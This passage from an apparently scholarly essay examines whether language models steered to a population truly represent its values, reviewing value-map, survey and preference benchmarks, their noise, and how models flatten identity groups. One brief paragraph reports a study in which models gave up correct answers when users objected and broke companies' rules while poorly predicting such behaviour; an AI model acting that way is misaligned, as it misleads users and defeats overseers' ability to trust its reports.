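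This is closer to substantive representation than any distance on a map, because the people themselves judge what the model did for them. But they may be judging something other than values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify the reasons participants gave for their preferences in 775 PRISM conversations about values or controversial subjects. Helpfulness appeared in 55.7% of their explanations and factual content in 29.5%, but agreement with their values in only 11.4%.

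People didn't consistently mention values more often when the replies they were choosing between differed more in the values they expressed. They mentioned values in 5.7% of conversations in the quarter of conversations with the smallest differences, a peak of 15.5% in the next quarter, and 10.4% in the quarter with the largest. People don't always state their reasons, and someone may call a reply helpful because it fits her values, so 11.4% could be an underestimate. Still, a developer can't assume that a model trained on such preferences has learned a population's values.

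Ratings also come from the person talking to the model. A client can judge how well her lawyer explains things to her, but that is weak evidence of how well he presents her case in court. If the invented government's model advises officials, the citizens it represents aren't in the conversation, so they have no reply to rate.

### Values people hold and values they think others hold

Yao and colleagues also built their own dataset, Re3Culture, from the responses of more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They checked each participant's ties to the culture, such as language, family background and length of residence, and recruited people of different ages, genders, and regions or ethnic groups. Participants filled in two standard values questionnaires. They also picked dilemmas they considered realistic and revealing of their culture, ranked the values that mattered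 in each, and wrote the answer they would recommend.

Participants did all of this twice, once for their own values and once for those they believed their community recognises or expects. Earlier datasets usually don't record which of these a participant had in mind. Yao and colleagues found that the two sets of values were similar but not identical.

People may misjudge their community's views for several reasons. They may give too much weight to highly visible norms, overlook less visible views, or repeat stereotypes. Their impression may also be out of date, because people can change their own minds before they notice that others have changed theirs. Silence can make the error worse. Suppose 40% of the mountain minority think that children should nurse their parents at home, but the other 60% keep quiet for fear of seeming heartless. Everyone hears only the 40%, and most people conclude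 that nearly all their neighbours hold that view.

The difference isn't always a mistake, though. A woman can know that her village expects her to nurse her mother and think the village is wrong. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) asked 200 people in five countries about situations in which a custom conflicts with someone's preference, such as whether a hungry guest in India should wait for the host to start eating. Participants said both what they would do and what would be socially appropriate. In Brazil and India, they were more willing to break with custom themselves than they thought appropriate. The reverse was true in the United States and South Africa, so perceived norms aren't always stricter than personal choices, though the differences were modest. Participants agreed with one another least about situations set in their own country.

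Re3Culture's instructions for the community perspective cover both what people value and what they expect of others. These need separate questions. If most people in a neighbourhood privately don't favour home nursing, a resident who believes they do is wrong, but might still be right that they would disapprove of a daughter who chose a nursing home.

Whether a representative should follow people's own values or their beliefs about what others value depends on its task. If a ministry asks what the mountain people want from the support law, the model should report the values they hold. Each member is an authority on her own wishes but can only guess at everyone else's. If the model reported those guesses, officials would conclude that nearly everyone wants home nursing when 60% don't, and if the mountain people used the model too, they would have another reason to keep quiet. A visitor who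 asks how to behave at a family dinner needs to know what the hosts expect, whatever they privately think of the custom. A trustee needs both kinds of information, because a daughter's interests may suffer if she defies her village's expectations.

In nearly all the cultures that Yao and colleagues tested, simulated members were closer to the values people attributed to their community than to the values people held themselves. One prompt asked for widely shared values, which may explain part of this, but another asked for a single respondent's personal view. Text on the web records what people say in public, so a model trained on it could easily learn a community's reputation better than its members' private opinions. The simulations also tended to fit people under 45 better than older people, and in Singapore they fitted the larger ethnic groups better than smaller ones such as Eurasians.

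The dataset has limits as a standard for other models. Participants had to be at least somewhat familiar with language models, which leaves out many older people, and the sample doesn't exactly match the national populations. The questionnaires are also poor guides to particular cases. A participant's answers predicted which of two values they would put first in a dilemma only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants who reach the same conclusion can also hold different values. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for misinformation, but one cared mostly about accuracy and the other about public safety and social order.

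### Exceptions to resemblance and delegation

In most of these evaluations, representing people means resembling them. Delegation is rarer and appears mainly in tests of digital twins, such as the Brazilian election study.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) measures something close to acceptance. It groups people by their position on an issue and defines a neutral reply as one that wins as much approval as possible from opposing sides. Unlike on OvertonBench, adding another perspective can lower the score, because including one group's view may lose another group's approval and long replies are harder to read. Developers of the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements for groups that disagree, likewise look at whether participants endorse the result. But people can approve of a reply without accepting the model that wrote it as their representative. For example,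 a citizen might find a foreign chatbot's summary of the care debate fair and still strongly object to it speaking for her country.

Sorensen and colleagues also propose "jury-pluralistic" benchmarks, which come closer to substantive representation. Each member of a jury drawn from the population rates a response, and a formula combines the ratings $j_1, \dots, j_n$ into one score:

$$w_\alpha = \left[\frac{j_1^{1-\alpha} + j_2^{1-\alpha} + \dots + j_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

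$\alpha$ sets how much inequality between jurors matters. At 0 the formula gives the plain average, and as $\alpha$ grows the score approaches the lowest rating. At exactly 1, the geometric mean replaces the formula. Suppose seven of ten jurors give one draft of the support law 9 points and the other three give it 1, while all ten give a milder draft 6. With $\alpha$ at 0, the first draft scores 6.6 and beats the milder one. With $\alpha$ at 2, it scores 2.6 and loses. The benchmark's designers therefore have to state openly how much a majority's enthusiasm can outweigh a minority's distress. The benchmark still measures what jurors think of a text, and they may misjudge how the law would affect them.

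Two experiments described earlier went further. Jarrett and colleagues compared participants' estimated benefits with and without digital stand-ins, and Fulay and colleagues had models score what was good for imaginary voters. In both experiments, a model estimated how people would fare.

| Evaluation | What researchers compare | What counts as success | Notion of representation | What it cannot see |
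|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value maps | A model's position with a country's average | A short distance | Descriptive: resembling the average member | Disagreement within the country |
| Knowledge tests | A model's answers with an answer key | Correct answers | None, though knowledge helps a representative | Opinions and interests |
| Consensus scoring | A model's answers with the community's consensus | Agreement with the consensus | Descriptive: resembling a typical member | The worth of dissent |
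| Personal choices and norms | A model's choices with what people would do or think appropriate | The same choices, in similar proportions | Descriptive | Compromises between custom and preference |
| Overton pluralism | The views in a reply with the views people hold | Every reasonable view and no invented ones | Descriptive, but without proportions | How many people hold each view |
| Steerable pluralism | A reply with the perspective in the prompt | A faithful reflection | Descriptive, or delegation if the reply carries out someone's wishes | Whether anyone wanted the model to speak for them |
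| Distributional pluralism | Two response distributions | A close match | Descriptive: resembling the whole population | People's reasons, and what happens to them |
| PRISM and Community Alignment | Replies, as users judge them | Users prefer the reply | Substantive: serving the user's wishes | People outside the conversation |
| Re3Culture | A model's values with those members hold or attribute to their community | A close match from a stated perspective | Descriptive | Whether members accept the model |
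| Balanced approval | Ratings of a reply from opposing sides | Approval from both | Close to symbolic: acceptance of a reply | Acceptance of the model itself |
| Jury benchmarks | Jurors' ratings of a response | A high combined rating | Substantive: serving wishes | Effects that jurors don't foresee |

None of the evaluations in the table measures accountability, and a test of a model's answers could hardly do so, because two copies of the same model would give the same answers even if citizens could withdraw one of them and had no power over the other. To measure accountability, an evaluator would have to examine the contract, the law and the record of past complaints.

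### Testing service and acceptance

To test substantive representation, researchers would have to follow what happens to people after the model has acted. The invented government could let the model draft the rules for a local care allowance in some randomly chosen districts and have officials draft them in the others. Before anyone saw a draft, residents would agree on what to measure, perhaps family income, hours spent nursing and whether carers kept their jobs. A year later, researchers would compare the districts separately for sons and daughters and for rich and poor, because a good average can hide gains that came from making one group worse off.

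They would also have to measure residents' wishes, since Pitkin's standard rules out serving people over their lasting objections. They could ask residents which rules they wanted, explain the drawbacks and ask again. If the model's rules left families better off but most residents still opposed the rules after hearing the case for them, the model would have served residents' interests without being responsive to their wishes.

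Researchers should test responsiveness separately. They could give the model a serious objection from residents and see whether it changes the draft or gives a good reason for keeping it. They should also try an irrelevant comment of the same length, because a model that rewrites its draft after any comment isn't responding to what residents said.

For symbolic representation, a poll that asks separately whether people use a model and whether they regard it as their own would show how many accept it, and an experiment could show why. A national university and a foreign company would each supply two models, one whose answers match the national survey closely and one whose answers match it poorly. Researchers would randomly assign citizens to try one of the four models, tell them truthfully who built it, and ask whether it could stand for the country. If about 60% accepted the university's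 models and 25% the company's, however well the answers matched, then resemblance would have little to do with acceptance, and a developer could not cite a good position on a value map as evidence that people accept its model. The researchers should ask again after the model has given an answer the participant dislikes, since people may accept a model more readily before that happens.

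## Whether survey-based tests measure a population's values

Most evaluations of steered models start from survey answers. A ministry that publishes a score of 0.9 assumes that slightly different questions would have produced about the same score, and that the score is evidence about values. Psychologists call a measurement reliable if repeating it gives about the same result, and valid if it captures what its users want to know. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms every morning is reliable, but it isn't a valid measure of height. An unreliable test can't be valid either, because a scale that shows 50 kilograms one minute and 90 the next isn't even a valid measure of weight.

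### Noise in the answers

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, checked the reliability of the value map that Tao and colleagues used. They put its ten questions to a dozen models, from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to small models for Chinese and Arabic speakers, and used survey data from 88 countries to draw the map. Each model got every question in 30 versions, which combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten ways of describing the respondent, such as "an average human being". It also got one version ten times over. For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

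$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

Each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ measures how much a model's answer varies when the prompt stays the same, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ how much it varies between the 30 versions, and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ how much the models' average answers differ from one another. If a model's answers to a ten-point question vary by 0.5 when the prompt is repeated and by 1.0 between versions, and the models' averages vary by 1.2, the ratio is 1.25. Asking the question once could not reliably distinguish this model from the average one.

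The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question (42%), and reached 5.56 in the worst case. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, about the average distance between GPT-4o and the countries in Tao and colleagues' study, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. All ten models that the team could place still landed in the self-expression half of the map, so the general Western lean seems real even though the exact positions are unreliable.

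The "signal" in this ratio is the spread between models, not between countries. If every developer trained its model to give similar answers, the ratio would rise even if each model's answers were as consistent as before. A model that always gives the same answer has a ratio of zero, regardless of which population's answers it matches. GPT-4o-mini had a median ratio of 0.00 and GPT-4o had 1.14, but this doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini represents any population better.

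Variation on repetition is not always noise, either. A model that matched the invented country's 40/30/20/10 split perfectly would have a $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ of about 1.0 on the four-point scale, because the citizens' own answers vary that much. Variation between tones is harder to justify, because a friendlier prompt changes nothing about the country.

Llama 3.1-8B refused to judge homosexuality or abortion, and AceGPT-7B, a model for Arabic speakers, refused to answer the question about national pride, so neither appears on the map. Rewording a question to avoid refusals can add noise. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is, that question became the noisiest of the ten. It dropped to sixth noisiest after they restored the survey's wording.

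Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had already found similar instability in five leading models of the time. They reversed the order of the options in 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between countries. They also had the models judge 600 pairs of job application letters, each rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The models' preferences changed when they had to give reasons before rating the letters, and sometimes when the prompt called them a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

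In one experiment, Khan and colleagues re-examined a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. The earlier study had forced the model to choose. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o picked it in every comparison, and when they removed it, the ranking of countries came back. Neither format is the correct one. A forced choice can expose a leaning that a neutral option can hide, and that leaning matters when the model really has to choose. But a developer who reports only one format can determine the result by choosing which format to report.

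The measured gap between a model and a population also depends on how researchers sample the model's answers. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four small models and measured the average squared gap between their answers and a country's. On this measure, Americans and Britons are 0.009 apart, and Germans and Iranians are 0.069 apart. When Mistral generated reasons before answering and Libovický sampled many replies, its answers were 0.022 from the Americans', within the range of differences between Western countries. When he used only its single most likely reply, the gap was 0.188, nearly three times the gap between Germans and Iranians. He recommends at least 100 samples, whereas most earlier studies took ten or fewer.

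### Opinions that go together

More samples and more wordings would reduce this noise, but they would not help with a problem that comes from examining only one question at a time.

Suppose a survey in the invented country asks whether the law should make children pay for their parents' care, and whether it should make parents pay for their children's studies. Half the citizens believe that family members owe each other support and say yes to both. The other half say no to both. A model gets each question right on average, but answers them independently:

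| Answers (care, studies) | Citizens | Simulated citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 50% | 25% |
| Yes, no | 0% | 25% |
| No, yes | 0% | 25% |
| No, no | 50% | 25% |

Statisticians call the shares in this table the joint distribution. The shares on one question alone are a marginal distribution, which comes from adding up the rows:

$$P(\text{care} = \text{yes}) = P(\text{yes},\text{yes}) + P(\text{yes},\text{no})$$

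This sum is 0.5 + 0 for the citizens and 0.25 + 0.25 for the model. Both marginals match exactly, so the model gets a perfect score on any measure that compares one question at a time. But half of its simulated citizens hold a combination of opinions that nobody in the country holds. If ten questions all divided the country this way, only about one simulated citizen in 500 would give the same set of answers as a real one.

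This model would give an official an accurate count of how many people support the care law, but it could badly mislead one looking for a compromise. It suggests that a quarter of the country wants children to pay for parents but not parents to pay for children, when a law on those lines would be no one's first choice. The error also matters because social scientists infer that people hold a value, such as family solidarity, partly from how their answers to different questions are related. A model that reproduces the separate answers but not the relationship between them provides no evidence that it holds that value.

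*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether real models make this kind of mistake. The researchers compared two ways of steering the small model Phi-3 towards ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. One was a prompt describing the group. The other was OpinionGPT, a set of Phi-3 versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on what members of these groups wrote on Reddit. The team asked 193 questions from the World Values Survey 500 times each. For every pair of questions, they worked out whether groups that scored high on one also scored high on the other, and compared this pattern with the one in human answers.

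Fine-tuning came closer than prompting to people's answers on single questions for eight of the ten groups. But the pattern of connections between its answers correlated at only 0.09 with the human pattern, compared with 0.16 for prompting. Shuffling the human data gave a correlation of about zero, and comparing two halves of the survey's respondents gave 0.999, so random variation in the survey can't explain the low correlation for fine-tuning. A developer who looked only at single questions would have chosen fine-tuning without noticing that it had lost most of the human pattern.

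This example covers only one small model, and the connections are between the average answers of ten overlapping groups, not between the answers of individuals. A model could get the groups wrong while still simulating plausible people, or the reverse. Libovický's study comes closer to individuals, because he asked all the questions in each conversation and treated each conversation as one respondent. When he measured the distance between patterns of connections, pairs of human populations were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart. Mistral's pattern was 1.62 from the Americans', in the same set-up that had brought its average answers so close to theirs. Mistral's answers were too strongly connected, whereas those of the model in the example are not connected at all. The people Mistral simulated held the opinions that go with their outlook more consistently than real people do.

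### A narrower range of people

Even if simulated people hold plausible combinations of opinions, they may still be too similar to one another. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026) compared models with 1,991 Chileans, 843 French people and 434 Brazilians who had each made at least 20 choices between pairs of policy proposals. The researchers gave models from three families a person's age, sex and position on a left–right scale, and had them make the same choices. They used the human and simulated choices to make two-dimensional maps of people and proposals, in which the positions predicted who would choose what. They then aligned the human and simulated maps by the proposals and compared how widely the people were scattered.

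In the main comparisons, the variance among simulated people was between 0.4% and 10.5% of the variance among real people. Variance is in squared units, so the typical simulated person was between about 6% and 32% as far from the centre of the map as the typical real person. The variance among simulated people stayed below the human level in all 270 repetitions of the mapping.

Some of this narrowing was inevitable because these models, like the Brazilian digital twins, couldn't distinguish between people who shared the same few details. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia acknowledge this, but their data can't show how much of the narrowing it explains. Giving the models each person's job, religion and family history would help to find out. For now, the result is strong evidence against simulating a public from three facts per person, and weaker evidence about what models could do with more facts.

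Another finding does not depend on how much the models knew. The original prompt gave a person's political position as a bare number. Adding a line explaining that 1 meant the extreme left and 10 the extreme right changed 28% of one model's choices for the Chileans. The model had tended to reverse which proposals appealed to the left and which to the right, but with the added line, the correlation between its pattern and the human one rose from −0.44 to 0.41. Yet agreement with the real people's choices rose by only about four percentage points, and the simulated Chileans became even more alike. Anyone who checked only whether left and right divided over the correct issues would have thought the model now represented Chile much better.

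### From answers to actions

People who use a steered model usually ask it for advice or have it write a letter or carry out a task, and seldom give it a multiple-choice test. Libovický points out that surveys rest on the assumption that people's answers reflect what they do. For example, a man who says that men should do their share of the housework may vote for a party that agrees. Libovický sees no guarantee that a language model's answers reflect what it does in the same way.

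*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that ten models reported in a standard questionnaire with those that guided their choices in 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit. Each option in a dilemma reflected a different value, such as security or tradition. The correlation between the two sets of values was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 Americans who did the same tasks, which suggests that models are only slightly less consistent than people.

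Some participants had almost opposite priorities in the dilemmas, while the priorities of every pair of models, whether from American or Chinese companies, had a correlation of at least 0.99. These models were not steered, but if steering changed only the questionnaire answers, governments in Asia and Europe could each publish a distinctive national profile for a model that gave both populations the same advice.

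Choosing one of four actions is still a multiple-choice test. *STONIC* (2026) gave 35 model configurations 5,144 situations and had them rate a response, choose between two responses or write freely. The models also filled in a values questionnaire. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median correlation in *STONIC* between a model's questionnaire and its free writing was 0.04, or practically zero. *STONIC* therefore proposes that researchers combine results from different formats only after showing that a model's values carry over from one format to another on the same situations.

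The gap between stated values and chosen actions also appears when the prompt names a culture. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) tests six models on 132 scenarios, one for each combination of 12 cultures and 11 topics. In a scenario about health in Nigeria, a model disagreed with valuing social power but then chose the action that expressed that value. The size of the gap varied by culture, so a model's stated answers may be less trustworthy for one population than for another.

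For models that act as agents, the closest evidence comes from comparing their predictions about themselves with their behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would behave in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected or breaking a company's rules while using its software. Across nine evaluations, the correlation between these predictions and the models' behaviour was 0.04. It was 0.16 when the same models were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead. Newer and larger models were no better at predicting their own behaviour. The study did not examine national values, but it gives reason for caution about relying on a steered model's predictions of what it would do for a population.

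Part of the gap between models' stated values and their choices comes from how researchers measure it. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values for each of 24 models, once from abstract comparisons ("which matters more?") and once from choices in dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the two rankings correlated at about 0.2 when the model had to choose every time. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons and the researchers dropped those answers. The model's strong stated preferences were thus a fair guide to its choices, while weak ones mostly added noise. But when models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, many did so nearly every time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. Staying neutral may be sensible, but the stated ranking then predicts very little about what a model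 will choose.

There is also evidence that steering can change behaviour. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025), fine-tuning models on survey answers changed their answers to new survey questions, their moral judgements of people's stories on Reddit and their decisions in a text-based game. This counts against the idea that survey training teaches models only how to fill in surveys. But the changes alone don't show that the models came to behave like any population.

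### People are inconsistent too

Holding models to a standard that people fail would be unfair. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse noticed that many Americans gave different answers when interviewers returned two years later, and concluded that much of the public had no real opinions on many issues. Christopher Achen replied in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that vague questions caused much of the instability. Once he allowed for measurement error, people's underlying opinions looked far more stable than their answers.

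The experiment by Huang and colleagues gives a recent figure. When a dilemma came up again with its four options in a different order, participants chose the same action 69.4% of the time. In the study by Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, models kept to the same proposal between 69% and 88% of the time when the two options swapped places. Agreement by chance is more likely with two options than with four, so a fair comparison has to correct for it:

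$$\frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

After correcting for chance, which is 25% for the people and 50% for the models, the people score 0.59 and the models score between 0.38 and 0.75. The two groups answered different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that only models are sensitive to order.

Achen's defence of human opinion works if the errors are random, because random errors cancel out over many questions, but a constant habit of agreeing does not cancel out. Psychologists therefore mix statements such as "I like to plan ahead" with opposites such as "I dislike planning". People who agree with one kind tend to disagree with the other. Didenko and colleagues cite a study of 56 models and 29 questionnaires by Meyer and colleagues, who found that models that agreed more with one kind of statement also agreed more with the opposite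 kind. The correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81 for the models, and between −0.69 and −0.82 for people. Meyer and colleagues estimate that such habits explain 81% to 90% of the variation in models' answers and 9% to 16% in people's. This difference is more serious than instability, because repeating a biased question does not remove the bias.

A survey answer may not mean the same thing in every country. If people in one country understand "supporting" their parents as sending money and people in another understand it as living with them, 70% agreement in both countries does not reflect the same opinion. Statisticians call a measure invariant if it works the same way in every group. The political scientist Boris Sokolov found that an index of "emancipative values" built from the World Values Survey is mostly not invariant, and that only the part about personal choices such as abortion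 is comparable across countries. Christian Welzel, who created the index, and several others reply that requiring strict invariance is excessive, while Meuleman and colleagues argue that ignoring invariance distorts the conclusions. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) mentions similar doubts about the survey but still uses it as the standard for models, as most researchers do.

Whether survey questions need to mean the same thing across countries depends on the claim. They must mean the same in Finland and Jordan to show that a model is closer to one than the other. Showing that a model answers as Jordanians do requires only Jordanians' answers to the same questions, though the model may still match the words without the meaning Jordanians give them.

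### A test that could settle the dispute

Defenders of survey-based tests can point to results that stay consistent when the wording changes. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models 224 scenarios, each with two legitimate options that reflected opposite values. They varied the topic, the model's role, the language and the randomness of its answers. A model's score could shift by more than 20% of the scale, but the ranking of the models stayed much the same.

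That is good evidence that the models differ in some lasting way. It doesn't show that any of them matches a population, because no people took the test, and a match depends on the scores themselves. A shift of 20 points could turn 70% support for a law into 50%. The ranking might also reflect a preference for whichever option came second. The option that counted towards the score was second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where an automatic check could identify it, and the order of the options never changed in the main test, so a model with that preference would have ranked high every time. The team plans to repeat the test with the order reversed.

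Better questioning methods also help. Liu and colleagues got higher scores by asking models for percentages, but those scores are stronger evidence that a model knows what people think than that it answers as they would.

Evidence from the models' internal states has the same limit. *The Culture Within* (2026) compares three models' internal states for 43 countries with those countries' survey answers. The models tended to have similar internal states for countries with similar answers, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.54, and geography explained only a small part of this relationship.

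It is unclear whether newer models will remove the problems. Mahajan and colleagues found a closer link between stated values and choices in more capable models, but only when the models could be neutral in stating their values and not in making choices. Blandfort and Pawar found no improvement in self-knowledge among frontier models, and Nguyen and Ahmad found that GPT-4o was noisier than its smaller version.

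A decisive experiment would use two countries that disagree about family duty. Researchers would steer the same base model towards each country and publish their prompts and predictions in advance, which Khan and colleagues recommend because it stops anyone from picking a flattering format afterwards. They would then survey citizens of both countries on questions that the models had never seen. The gap between the two models' answers should be about as large as the gap between the two populations, and much larger than any change caused by rewording. The models should also reproduce the combinations of opinions that people hold.

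The models would then talk to people worried about an ageing parent and divide a fixed budget between home care and nursing homes. Several hundred citizens of each country would divide the same budget. Suppose that citizens of one country gave home care 65% of the money and citizens of the other gave it 45%. If the two models also differed by about 20 points in the same direction, whatever the wording of the task, sceptics would have to accept that steering had given the models more than a set of survey answers. If the models differed on the survey but divided the budget almost identically, their high scores would show only that they had learned how each population fills in a questionnaire. If the citizens' own budgets were the same in both countries, the fault would lie with the survey, which would have recorded a disagreement that didn't affect how people divided the money.

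## Whose values count, and disagreement inside the population

Before researchers can survey a country, somebody has to decide whom to ask. The government in the example asked citizens living in the country. Other choices would have given different answers about the support law. The figures below are invented, and everyone in them has an opinion.

| Population | Size | Support for the law | Reason for the difference |
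|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens living in the country | 10 million | 70% | The government's own survey |
| All residents | 11 million | 65% | Only 15% of the million foreign residents are in favour |
| Citizens at home and in the diaspora | 12.5 million | 62% | Only 30% of the 2.5 million emigrants are in favour |
| Speakers of the national language | 18 million | 48% | All citizens at home speak it, but so do eight million people across the border, of whom 20% are in favour |
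| Users of the model | 1 million | 45% | Most users are young |
| An Indigenous nation within the state | 300,000 | 25% | By custom, the whole clan shares the care of old people |

The law has a majority in some of these populations and not in others, although everyone answered the same question. There is a case for each population. Citizens at home elect the government, so they can authorise a model and dismiss it. Foreign residents may have to obey the law, which gives them a claim to be heard under Grant and Keohane's participation model. Emigrants may have ageing parents at home. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrew Rehfeld denies that constituencies should depend on where people live at all.

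A model may learn the values of a population its developers never chose. It is easier to sort training text by language than by the author's citizenship, so a model trained on the national language also learns from the eight million people across the border who speak it. Feedback collected from a company's customers reflects only those customers' opinions. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps American school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. After training on their feedback, the chatbot mentions the grant less often, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms the students who need it.

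The Indigenous nation has the opposite problem, because it is inside the surveyed population but, at 3% of citizens, hardly affects the result. If its support for the law rose from 25% to 75%, the countrywide figure would rise by only 1.5 percentage points, which many surveys could not detect. A model could therefore be completely wrong about the nation and still match the country almost perfectly. Many other groups are just as small, so we can't tell from size alone which ones need a model or a representative of their own. Melissa Williams argues that a group's past experiences, which she calls memory, partly determine its political boundaries, and that a lasting pattern of marginalisation can justify guaranteeing it a presence. Even then, people can draw the boundary in the wrong place. Gaitana IA, for example, came from one Zenú community but stood for a seat that belongs to Indigenous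 Colombians in general.

### One representative and many people

Members of a chosen population may still disagree. Young argued that one person can never be identical with the many people she represents, however much she resembles them. Her example is a Latino representative who may unintentionally represent straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she concluded that likeness is not the main source of a representative's legitimacy. She preferred to think of representation as a relationship between people who remain different, in which the represented can disagree about what their representative should say.

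Suzanne Dovi goes further and describes representation as a filter that always makes some people absent while it makes others present. She says people can be present by attending, speaking or voting. The matching absences are vacancies, silences and "stoppages", when representatives don't use their power to decide. If the ministry gives a model the mountain minority's seat in a consultation, the vacancy becomes hard to see because the model answers questions from that seat. Dovi also points out that people can benefit from being absent. The minority's council might boycott a consultation it considers a sham, but the boycott would lose much of its force if the ministry could report that a model representing the minority had taken part.

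John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer suggest that representatives sometimes stand for discourses instead of people. A discourse is roughly a shared way of thinking about a subject, with its own concepts, assumptions and judgements. They had in mind bodies such as the World Trade Organization, whose decisions affect far more people than could take part. In the invented country, care might be a family duty in one discourse, a public service in another, and work that falls unfairly on daughters in a third. The woman of fifty could recognise her own views in the first and the third.

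This proposal suits language models in one respect, because they learn from text, which preserves arguments much better than it preserves who made them. A ministry that wanted the main discourses on care also wouldn't have to decide first whether emigrants count. But somebody still has to choose which discourses to include, and a list of them doesn't show how many people hold each one. People would also still have to authorise a representative or withdraw their support, because a discourse can't do either.

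### Evidence that models flatten groups

Unlike a human representative, a model can answer as a thousand different people. This helps meet Young's objection only if those thousand differ from one another in roughly the ways real people do.

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested whether models asked to answer as a member of a group give answers more like those of members or those of outsiders imitating them. The study had 3,200 participants and covered 16 American identities, such as Black women, millennials and people with impaired vision. For each identity, the researchers collected free-text answers from members and from outsiders who tried to answer as a member would. They then had four models answer in the same role, 100 times for each identity, and used six measures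 to compare the models' answers with both sets of human answers.

Asked what life is like for such a person in America, the models often answered more like the outsiders than like members of the group. Out of 24 comparisons for each identity (six measures for each of four models), the answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 23 for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Asked about immigration as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about not being able to see the crowds at the border properly. Wang and colleagues attribute the resemblance to outsiders to the training text, which seldom identifies its author. When a text does mention an identity, the author may well be an outsider. Giving the model a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" often brought its answers closer to the group's. Wang and colleagues found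 no such misportrayal on tasks like judging whether a message was offensive.

The models' answers were also less varied than people's on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 tended to fall into only three. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, did not solve the problem, because GPT-4 began to produce nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

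All four models date from 2023. Wang and colleagues predicted that newer models would have the same faults as long as developers trained them to produce the most likely text, and research from 2026 mostly supports this prediction for one fault, the lack of variety in answers. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 invented characters, each defined by up to 26 attributes. The models answered a personality questionnaire as each character, and the researchers compared the results with the answers of 2,058 real people. The share of real people whose answers were close to those of at least one character ranged from 80% for the best model to 6% for the worst. One model gave the middle answer 83.7% of the time. Adding more characters barely raised the share of people matched, and extra training in role-play reduced it from 47% to 16% for one model and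 from 64% to 38% for another.

Personality is not the same as values. Some of the gap may also come from comparing different populations, since the invented characters were not a sample of the 2,058 people. But other studies have found a similar pattern. In *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026), simulated people who each made one choice clustered on a single option in 85% of cases, usually the one that seemed most rational. They also did so on questions of taste, such as food, where no answer is more rational than another.

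Adding more detail to the descriptions doesn't seem to help either. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026), simulated people became more alike as researchers added attributes, and simulated groups did not reliably disagree more where real groups did. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia found that three models matched Chileans' actual choices less often when told each person's position on a left–right scale. This happened in all six comparisons they ran. The models seem to have relied too heavily on that position to predict a person's opinions.

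This evidence counts mainly against building a population out of simulated individuals. When asked for percentages, a model can still report that a group is divided, as Liu and colleagues found. But an official who interviews fifty simulated members of the mountain minority may get the same opinion from all of them.

### How training settles disagreement

The usual way of training a language model on human feedback removes the differences between people that simulations try to reproduce. People compare pairs of replies and say which they prefer. Developers pool these judgements and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each reply a single score. They then train the language model to produce replies that score highly. The score doesn't record who preferred what, so a reply everyone finds acceptable can get the same score as one that half the people love and the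 other half hate.

Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what this procedure does when people disagree. With enough data, and if every pair of replies is equally likely to come up, the scores put the replies in the same order as the Borda count. For reply $a$, this can be written as the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other $m-1$ replies:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

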